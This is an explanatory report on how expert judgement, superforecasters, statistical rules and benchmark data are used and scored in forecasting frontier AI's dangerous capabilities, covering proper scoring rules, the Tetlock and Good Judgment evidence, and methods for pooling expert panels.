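# Expert judgement and benchmark data in forecasting the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI

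## What is forecast, who forecasts it and how forecasts are scored

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A dangerous capability is something such a system can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers and governments need to forecast these capabilities because they want to know about them before anyone uses them to do damage. Their forecasts can draw on human judgement and AI systems' test scores.

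OpenAI faced a typical decision in July 2025, when it was about to launch ChatGPT agent, a model that could do multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. The company had to judge whether the model would give a novice real help towards a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, that enables anyone with a basic technical background to create a known threat. High is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has committed to added safeguards. Automated tests are only proxies for this level. A score above a preset "indicative threshold" means that the model may have reached it, and the company's Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence by "holistic judgment". OpenAI treated the launch as High, according to its *ChatGPT agent System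 Card*.

OpenAI did the same for the main reasoning model in GPT-5. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. This explanation is preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Opus 4, saying that because test results had improved, it could no longer "confidently rule out" such help to people with a basic scientific education. Neither explanation includes a probability. "We cannot rule it out" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance, and readers cannot later check whether it was accurate.

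Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical biological levels.

### Three targets

Arguments about these decisions often fail to distinguish between a future benchmark score, a real-world ability and the probability of harm. OpenAI's framework separates them. It has indicative thresholds for test scores and capability thresholds for what a model lets somebody do. A separate column of the same table gives the associated risk. For the High biological level, that risk is more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors using known agents.

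A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI systems. "By 31 December some model will answer 80% of this virology test correctly" is a forecast of a benchmark score, and checking it takes little more than running the test. Before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, for example, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model as highly capable on all the group's biology benchmarks. Some ambiguity remains, because a score depends on the tools and settings that the testers give the model. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get a system to do.

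Forecasts of real-world ability concern uplift, the change in a person's or group's success that comes from access to an AI system. To measure it, researchers recruit people, give the model to only some of them, and set them all to work on harmless stand-in tasks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares benchmarks with uplift trials. Benchmarks are cheap, but they do not measure whether a motivated person could turn a model's knowledge into a weapon. Uplift trials are informative but expensive, and their participants and facilities may not resemble those of a likely attacker. Developers also use tests that fall between the two. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, on benign organisms. This is closer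 to real laboratory work than a quiz is, but it involves no novice and no physical laboratory.

Because trials are scarce, forecasts of ability are often settled by someone's judgement. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the High level. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* made the same prediction. Four weeks later, OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI therefore both made the prediction and decided that it had come true. The label does not show whether a novice could in fact have done the work.

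The probability of harm depends on much more than the model. Someone has to want to cause harm, obtain materials, get past the developer's safeguards, avoid detection and carry out the attack successfully. OpenAI points out that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. No experiment can check a forecast of such harm, so the only evidence is whether an attack happens. Even an attack could be disputed as evidence, since the attacker might have succeeded without the AI. If a warning leads a developer to add safeguards and no attack follows, it may be unclear whether the warning was wrong or the safeguards worked. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes the company as finding it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before it settles on safeguards.

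Conditional forecasts connect these targets. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened, for instance the chance of a major biological attack in a given year if some released model has reached the High level. The full probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm | capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm | no capability).

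In an invented example, a forecaster gives the capability a 40% chance of appearing, and puts the chance of harm at 1% with it and 0.3% without it. The total chance of harm is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.58%. The 0.3% is the baseline risk, the estimated risk without help from AI. Two people can agree on the 0.58% but disagree about every figure behind it, and so about what to do. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. The gap between 1% and 0.3% is the effect of the capability only if the two imagined worlds are otherwise alike. A forecaster may not have assumed this, since a world in which AI advanced that fast could also differ in its politics and defences.

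### Four sources of a forecast

Domain experts, such as virologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers, know from professional experience where real work tends to fail and which obstacles a written test leaves out. But forecasting dangerous capabilities draws on knowledge from two professions. A virologist may know exactly what defeats beginners in a laboratory but have little idea what next year's models will do, while a machine-learning researcher may have the opposite problem. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which allows for outside opinions from specialists in fields such as biological risk who "may not necessarily be AI experts".

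Superforecasters are generalists who qualify through their measured accuracy on earlier questions. They usually know less about the subject than experts do, but more about turning scattered evidence into a probability. Their only credential is their track record, which can only include questions that have already resolved, few of which will have been about catastrophes.

Statistical extrapolation fits a curve to past data and extends it. The data may be benchmark scores or time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate). Anyone can repeat the calculation and see which assumptions the result depends on. But the method needs a series of past values, which exists for benchmarks and not for AI-assisted catastrophes. Estimating the probability of harm from a curve therefore requires someone to judge what the scores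 imply.

The last source is a simple rule that requires no insight. One such rule, "no change", predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. Another predicts that last year's gain will repeat, and a third gives the base rate, which is how often such events have occurred in comparable cases. These rules serve mainly as a yardstick, since an expert panel that cannot beat "no change" has added nothing to the forecast. How hard they are to beat depends on the question. "No change" is easy to beat on a benchmark while scores are climbing, but when the question is whether a catastrophe will occur this year, a forecast of "no, as last year" will look excellent nearly every time.

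In practice the sources overlap. Experts look at trend lines, superforecasters read what experts write, and anyone who fits a curve has to use judgement to choose its shape. Organisers also combine several people's forecasts into one, and the rule they use can change the result.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happen. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve, because someone who answers every question with the base rate will be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that, on questions with low prior probability, giving the base rate produces better calibration than an honest attempt to forecast.

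A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, with lower numbers better here. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best score, on average, by reporting their true belief. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reserves "strictly proper" for rules under which any other report does worse. Some simple rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), someone who believes in a 70% chance and reports it expects an average penalty of 0.42, but could cut that to 0.30 by claiming 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting correct yes-or-no calls is also flawed, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit.

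*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists two strictly proper rules that forecasters use widely. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), they are

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

In an invented example, three forecasters are asked whether any model will score above 80% on a certain benchmark by the end of the year. They put the chance at 60%, 70% and 80%. The true chance in this example is 70%, which nobody would know in real life.

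| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Brier, on average | Log, if yes | Log, if no | Log, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.220 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.220 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.639 |

The 80% forecaster scores best if a model passes the mark, and the 60% forecaster scores best if none does. The forecaster who was right about the odds scores best only over many such questions, not on this one. One resolved question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well.

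If t is the true probability and p is the forecast, the expected Brier score is t(1 − t) + (t − p)². *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives this decomposition in slightly different notation. The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecasting skill can reduce it. The second is the square of the forecaster's error, so forecasts ten points too high and ten points too low raise the expected score by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident 80% forecast does slightly worse than the underconfident 60% one, and the difference grows as the probabilities approach 0% or 100%. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

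The logarithmic score is also easy to interpret, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. For independent questions, adding a forecaster's scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The difference between two forecasters' totals therefore shows which of them gave the full set of outcomes a higher probability, and by what factor.

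### Why rare harms defeat ordinary scoring

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. That tenfold difference is enormous for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If ten years pass without the catastrophe, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 99.0% (0.999¹⁰) and the second 90.4% (0.99¹⁰), a ratio of 1.09. An observer who began by trusting both equally should now favour the lower figure by about 52 to 48. It would take some 330 years without the catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1. The forecasters' Brier scores for each such year are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

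If the catastrophe does happen once in the decade, the evidence favours the higher figure more strongly, by about 9 to 1, but by then the forecast has failed in its purpose. For the year of the event, the two Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980, while the logarithmic scores are further apart, at 6.9 and 4.6. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event whose true chance is 10%. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though the 0% forecast is the one that could get people killed. The paper concludes that the Brier score "cannot be trusted" to choose between two forecasts. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because a forecast of 10% would still beat both, but the warning is fair when all the available forecasts are wrong and the danger is false reassurance. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring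 rules* (2021) is milder, suggesting that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

When a question set mixes rare events with ordinary questions, a good overall Brier score is weak evidence of skill on the rare events, which matter most here. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin-flip questions averages about 0.125. Another, with no insight into the rare events but some skill on the other questions, averages about 0.1 and looks clearly better.

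Grading people only on the disasters that occurred makes things worse, because whoever always predicted disaster would win. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this practice is bound to discredit even the most skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict. It describes scoring all cases, including those where no disaster occurred, as arguably the only remedy. Seismologists can do that with some hope of success because they can divide the map and the calendar into thousands of small cells and score each one, whereas the world as a whole provides only one case a year.

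*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that wrong or ambiguous resolutions stop a scoring rule from being strictly proper. When an event is rare, even a small error rate can reward the wrong forecast. If the true chance is 1% and judges misreport 5% of outcomes in either direction, the recorded frequency is nearly 6%, and a forecaster who says 6% will on average outscore one who correctly says 1%. Judges can easily make such errors on questions like "did AI materially help the attacker?"

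Evidence about who forecasts rare harms well therefore has to be indirect. Researchers score people and methods on questions that do resolve, such as benchmark results, trial outcomes or events in politics and economics, and then have to argue that the same skill applies to rare harms.

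## Experts, generalists and statistical rules compared in other fields

Most of the scored comparisons come from psychology, medicine and politics. People who cite them often merge two claims. One is that formulas predict better than individual experts when there are many past cases to learn from. The other is that generalists with good track records predict novel events better than experts. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Psychologists have been collecting it since the 1950s, while only a handful of studies compare generalists with experts, and most of those have serious flaws.

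### Formulas against professionals

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of about 20 studies. In each, professionals (mostly clinical psychologists) and a simple statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had.

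The usual statistical rule is a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Analysts normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that much cruder weights can be good enough. In one of his examples, faculty at the University of Oregon rated psychology graduate students some years after admission. A fitted model used the students' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Putting the three factors on a common scale and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings.

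The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes both models' results. But Dawes and his colleague Corrigan reported four other comparisons, and in all of them equal weights predicted outcomes better than the average human judge. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome.

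| Task and judges | Judges, on average | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 80 students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, 41 students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
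| Later faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Researchers build a "model of the judge" by fitting a linear model to one person's predictions, rather than to the outcomes, and then using it to predict in that person's place. These models beat the people they imitated in all five studies, apparently because they apply a person's policy more consistently than the person does. Linear models with random weights, where only the sign of each weight was fixed in advance, did about as well on average. So the judges' useful knowledge was which factors to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome, while their sense of how much each factor mattered added little.

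Dawes looked at the 29 clinical psychologists individually, since an average could obscure a few very good judges. Only 5 beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted model.

He also gives the mathematical reason why adding up weak indicators works. Take M indicators on a common scale, with an average correlation of v with the outcome and an average correlation of c with one another. The correlation of their sum with the outcome is

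r = Mv / √(M + M(M − 1)c).

In an invented example, three indicators each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another. Their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.9/√4.2, or about 0.44. If the three were copies of one another, that correlation would stay at 0.3. Likewise, a developer gains little from adding up several benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing.

Statistical rules can still need experts to supply their inputs. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings had practically no relationship to how long the patients lived, because the doctors combined the features badly. A regression on the same coded features did predict survival.

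A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found a more modest advantage for formulas. Across studies of human health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than trained professionals, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 10% gain is still useful, and a formula takes little effort to apply.

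Fitted weights need far more data than the few AI uplift trials can supply. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 past cases for each indicator, so a model with three indicators would need 45 to 60. Equal weights can be set without past outcomes, but testing whether they work still requires outcomes. Dawes also limits his claim to comparisons in which the expert and the formula use the same codable information, so an expert who knows something the formula leaves out may still do better.

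Another problem is that correlations only measure how well a method ranks cases. Dawes defends them by arguing that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best applicants. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know how capable the model is, and correctly ranking it above last year's model doesn't establish that.

### Tetlock's political experts

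For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events and compared them with what happened. The popular summary is that the experts did little better than chance and no better than amateurs. Kahneman and Klein give a version of this summary, saying that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

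That summary seems to be wrong about the amateurs. Gavin Leech, who runs the research consultancy Arb with Misha Yagudin, reports going back to Tetlock's book in the discussion beneath their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). He says the main experiment compares people with PhDs forecasting within their own area with people with PhDs forecasting outside it. Tetlock calls the outsiders "dilettantes" and defines the word only in the last appendix. Leech also notes a vast gap between the experts and a group of undergraduates. On this reading, specialist knowledge of a region added little to a general training in the subject, which is a much narrower finding than "experts are no better than anyone else".

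The book supports the claim about formulas. Leech and Yagudin write in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) that statistical models still outperformed the few human forecasters whom researchers had sampled by 2005. The book cannot support the claim about superforecasters, because nobody had identified any when it was published.

Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' failure to the task itself. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and conclude that long-term political forecasting "is simply impossible". This may be right about forecasts over decades, but it applies less to whether a government will fall within a year, which is closer to what Tetlock and his colleagues tried to forecast next.

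### The Good Judgment Project and the intelligence analysts

In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a four-year forecasting tournament. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, an article by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, says that IARPA selected five groups from universities and industry. The project, which Tetlock helped lead, gathered thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning, put some into teams and tried different ways of pooling their answers. Each year it designated the most accurate 2% as superforecasters.

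AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's leaders as saying that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and university rivals by 30% to 70%. These results are good evidence that selection, training and pooling improve a crowd's forecasts, but they do not show that the crowd was better than experts, because its opponents were other crowds.

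The famous claim that top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data comes from a Washington Post column by David Ignatius in November 2013. The evidence usually cited for it is an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. The study compared the project's forecasts with those of an internal prediction market, in which intelligence analysts traded on the same questions for points. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say that the comparison covered 139 questions and ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius must have relied on other evidence or on very partial results.

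The size of the outsiders' lead depends almost entirely on how the project combined their forecasts. Leech and Yagudin's two accounts give these comparisons with the analysts' market:

| How the outsiders' forecasts were combined | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted pool | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | about 10% more accurate, not statistically significant |
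| Simple average | notably less accurate |

The weighted pool gave more influence to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The researchers also chose this method after seeing that it did best out of many, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it. Nobody applied the same treatment to the analysts' forecasts. The comparison of the two markets is fairer, and neither market clearly did better.

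The scoring may also have helped the pool. The study averaged each question's Brier scores over the days it was open. Leech and Yagudin point out that this is not a proper scoring rule when a question can resolve early, because it rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of an early event. The project's pooled forecasters had this incentive, but the traders in the two markets did not.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that the pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and that no data exist comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. They argue indirectly that a market made up only of superforecasters would presumably have beaten the analysts' market too. The weighted pool beat the analysts' market by 34.7%, and the following year a superforecasters' market was about as accurate as the weighted pool. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the result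 carries over from one year's questions to the next. It also compares generalists whom the project had selected for accuracy with analysts whom nobody had selected for it. The proper comparison would be with a market restricted to the most accurate analysts, but no such market existed.

It is also unclear how far the analysts were acting as experts, since someone who specialises in the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. Still, outsiders with public information traded about as accurately as insiders with secrets, which is surprising. But secret information does sometimes help. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February 2022.

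The analysts' market is an imperfect stand-in for the written reports that agencies give policymakers. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the two and found the market more accurate. Because the reports rarely give probabilities, they had five other analysts read the reports and supply numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that those analysts first stated their own forecasts on the same questions. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the numbers they supposedly drew from the reports. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' own forecasting accuracy more than the accuracy of the reports.

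Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) nevertheless describe the market's forecasts as often more accurate than traditional analysis. The market has since closed.

### Few studies compare like with like

A fair test would give experts and generalists the same questions on the same dates, with equal chances to update, and would pool similar numbers of each in the same way. Forecasters who answer a week later can use an extra week of news, and individual errors cancel out less in an average of three experts than in an average of three hundred volunteers.

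Leech and Yagudin looked for studies comparing forecasters with experts and found very few good tests. In some studies, the experts had goals besides accuracy. Others had too few experts to produce a good pooled forecast. Only one unpublished study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters led by about 3%. Leech and Yagudin were 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple statistical models, but they would not say the same about forecasters beating experts. They searched for only about two working weeks, so they could have missed relevant studies. However, their conclusion runs against the interests of Yagudin, who co-leads a professional forecasting group.

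Warren Hatch, replying for Good Judgment, complained that most of the research in the review does not include superforecasters. He is right, and the same objection applies to people who cite that research to show that superforecasters beat experts.

The study that compared two crowds was about infectious disease. The Institute for Progress article describes what appears to be the same project, which the forecasting company Hypermind ran with 217 questions. The article reports the same 3% edge for experienced forecasters over the average expert, but people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, and the 3% may understate the forecasters' usual advantage. A different study, which Leech and Yagudin considered the best in their review, found that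 forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus users collectively beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths by certain dates. The number of cases recorded next week depends largely on how many people already have the virus and how many get tested. Anyone who follows the data closely can estimate both, and professional epidemiologists may have more important work to do. Explaining how a new virus spreads, or which measures would slow it, is a different skill that case-count questions hardly test. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, reportedly found such explanations more useful than forecasts.

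Leech and Yagudin write that statistical models do extremely well on continuous trends and stable quantities with plenty of clean, fresh data. Epidemics often don't meet these conditions, because the records are incomplete at first and people change their behaviour when they see the forecasts. The same conditions explain why Meehl found that formulas beat clinicians, while later research found that the best human forecasters beat statistical models. Meehl's formulas were applied to many similar cases, whereas the tournament questions were mostly about events with few close precedents. For the fields that researchers have studied, Leech and Yagudin tentatively rank top forecasters slightly ahead of experts and markets, with mixtures of people and models probably best of all.

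### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders. In their joint paper, they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

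Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Infection produces early signs, the nurses saw many infants, and they soon learned whether they had been right. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a publicly known cue that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

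James Shanteau had earlier sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. He listed astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts among the good performers, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Intelligence analysts may perform poorly partly because they get too little feedback. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates.

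Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. People cannot sense the limits of their own skill. Their confidence often reflects how coherent a story is, so weak evidence can make them very certain if it all supports the same conclusion.

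### Which conditions AI forecasting meets

Benchmark forecasts come closest to meeting the conditions. New models appear every few months and testers publish their scores, so a forecaster can make dozens of predictions a year and learn how each turned out. The environment is also fairly regular while scores follow a trend. It becomes less regular when a new training method changes the trend, or when a benchmark reaches saturation (the best systems solve nearly all of it) and its replacement has no past scores.

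Technical knowledge may matter more in forecasting AI capabilities than it did in forecasting politics. Predicting how a new capability will emerge requires some understanding of how developers train models. Leech and Yagudin give a 40% probability that it might be better to look for competent machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists. This is a guess by two informed people, and contests on AI questions, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provide better evidence.

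Forecasts of real-world ability are a good example of fractionated expertise. A virologist who has trained students for twenty years has watched many beginners fail and has usually found out why. Because that environment is regular and gives prompt feedback, there is good reason to trust the virologist's judgement about where an unaided novice would get stuck. Almost nobody has yet seen enough cases to learn whether a chatbot's advice would get the novice unstuck, but the virologist may feel just as sure about that. On this part of the forecast, the expert's main contribution may be knowing what to look for, as Dawes argued.

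Forecasts of catastrophic harm meet neither condition. Forecasters get almost no feedback, and the little they get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein borrow from Robin Hogarth the idea of a "wicked" environment, in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected them. Feedback on AI warnings can mislead in the opposite direction. If a warning prompts effective safeguards, the forecaster may look like an alarmist, and colleagues may learn to worry less.

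Superforecasters get no more feedback on catastrophes than virologists do, and they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved within a year. Meehl and Dawes's work gives a government no reason to prefer superforecasters' estimates of biological risk to virologists', because it showed formulas outperforming experts where there were hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes.

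## Ways to pool the judgements of several experts

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts beat the intelligence analysts' market only when researchers combined them in certain ways. The method also matters when a panel is asked about a dangerous capability, because experts rarely agree and the final number depends partly on how the organisers pool their answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural pooling, in which a group works out a joint answer, from mathematical pooling, in which a formula combines separate answers. Some procedures use both, letting the experts talk before applying the formula.

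### Four formulas applied to one panel

Suppose four experts estimate the chance that some model released next year will reach a certain capability threshold. They say 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

The mean is 23.8%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 15%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the fourth root, because there are four experts. The odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5, and the result is 0.216, which converts back to a probability of 0.216/1.216, or 17.8%. Extremizing pushes the pooled probability away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds fall to 0.101 and the probability to 9.1%.

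The highest of these results is 2.6 times the lowest, although the experts' judgements are the same in each case. The formulas also differ in how much the result changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | If the 60% were 90% | If the 5% were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.8% | 31.3% | 22.5% |
| Median | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.8% | 25.3% | 7.4% |
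| The same, extremized (power 1.5) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 2.2% |

The mean makes sense when the organiser thinks that one expert has the right picture but cannot tell which. If each of four experts has a one-in-four chance of being right, the overall probability is exactly the mean of their estimates. For rare harms, the most worried expert can strongly influence the mean. If three experts say 0.1% and the fourth says 10%, the mean is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the fourth expert, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.3%. The mean's sensitivity to one estimate is useful if the fourth expert knows something the others do not, but harmful if they were careless.

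The median works well when some panel members may have misread the question or exaggerated to influence a decision, because it does not depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. For the same reason, an outlier who has seen better evidence has little effect on it.

The geometric mean of odds is what statisticians call "externally Bayesian", meaning that the panel reaches the same forecast whether the organiser pools the experts' answers before or after they update on shared evidence. Suppose a new test result is three times as likely if the threshold will be reached as if it won't. Each expert should then triple their odds. The geometric mean of odds gives 39.4% in either order, while the mean gives 48.3% if the organiser pools first and 40.8% if the experts update first. The geometric mean is therefore attractive when a panel will keep receiving shared evidence, but a single answer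 of 0% makes the pooled answer 0%, whatever the other experts say.

Extremizing is justified when the experts hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence and moves to 20%. Someone who had seen all four pieces would multiply the odds together and arrive at 0.4%. Averaging leaves the panel at 20%, which would be right only if all four had seen the same evidence. Real panels fall in between, so the power to which the pooled odds should be raised lies between 1 and the number of experts. Estimating that power requires many resolved questions, which the Good Judgment Project had but a panel on biological risk lacks.

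There is a worse problem with extremizing forecasts of rare events. The usual formula assumes that somebody with no evidence would say 50%. If the base rate is really 1%, all four experts in the example have evidence that pushed them upwards, and combining their evidence should push the pooled forecast up too. With g for the geometric mean of the experts' odds and b for the base-rate odds, the corrected formula is

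pooled odds = b × (g/b)^1.5.

This gives 50% instead of 9.1%. An organiser who extremizes without thinking about the base rate could therefore turn a serious warning into reassurance.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with several rounds of questionnaires. The experts first answer alone and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior colleague and to change their minds without embarrassment.

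The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Each expert researches the question and answers it privately. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses them, and each expert privately gives a second answer. The organisers average the second answers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, explains that the discussion is meant to produce a shared understanding of terms, not consensus, so that peer pressure does not distort scores. Other teams have used the protocol in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*.

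When the answer is a quantity, an IDEA question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best guess and adding a token margin on either side. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* lists reduced anchoring and overconfidence among the reasons for asking for ranges. That study needed only the first three parts because its experts were estimating probabilities.

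The fourth part, the expert's confidence in their range, lets analysts compare ranges from different experts. For example, an expert might predict that between 10 and 40 of 100 novices would finish a harmless laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare this with a colleague's 90% range, analysts usually multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 5 to 50. This is a rough fix, because the expert might have given different numbers if asked for a 90% range directly.

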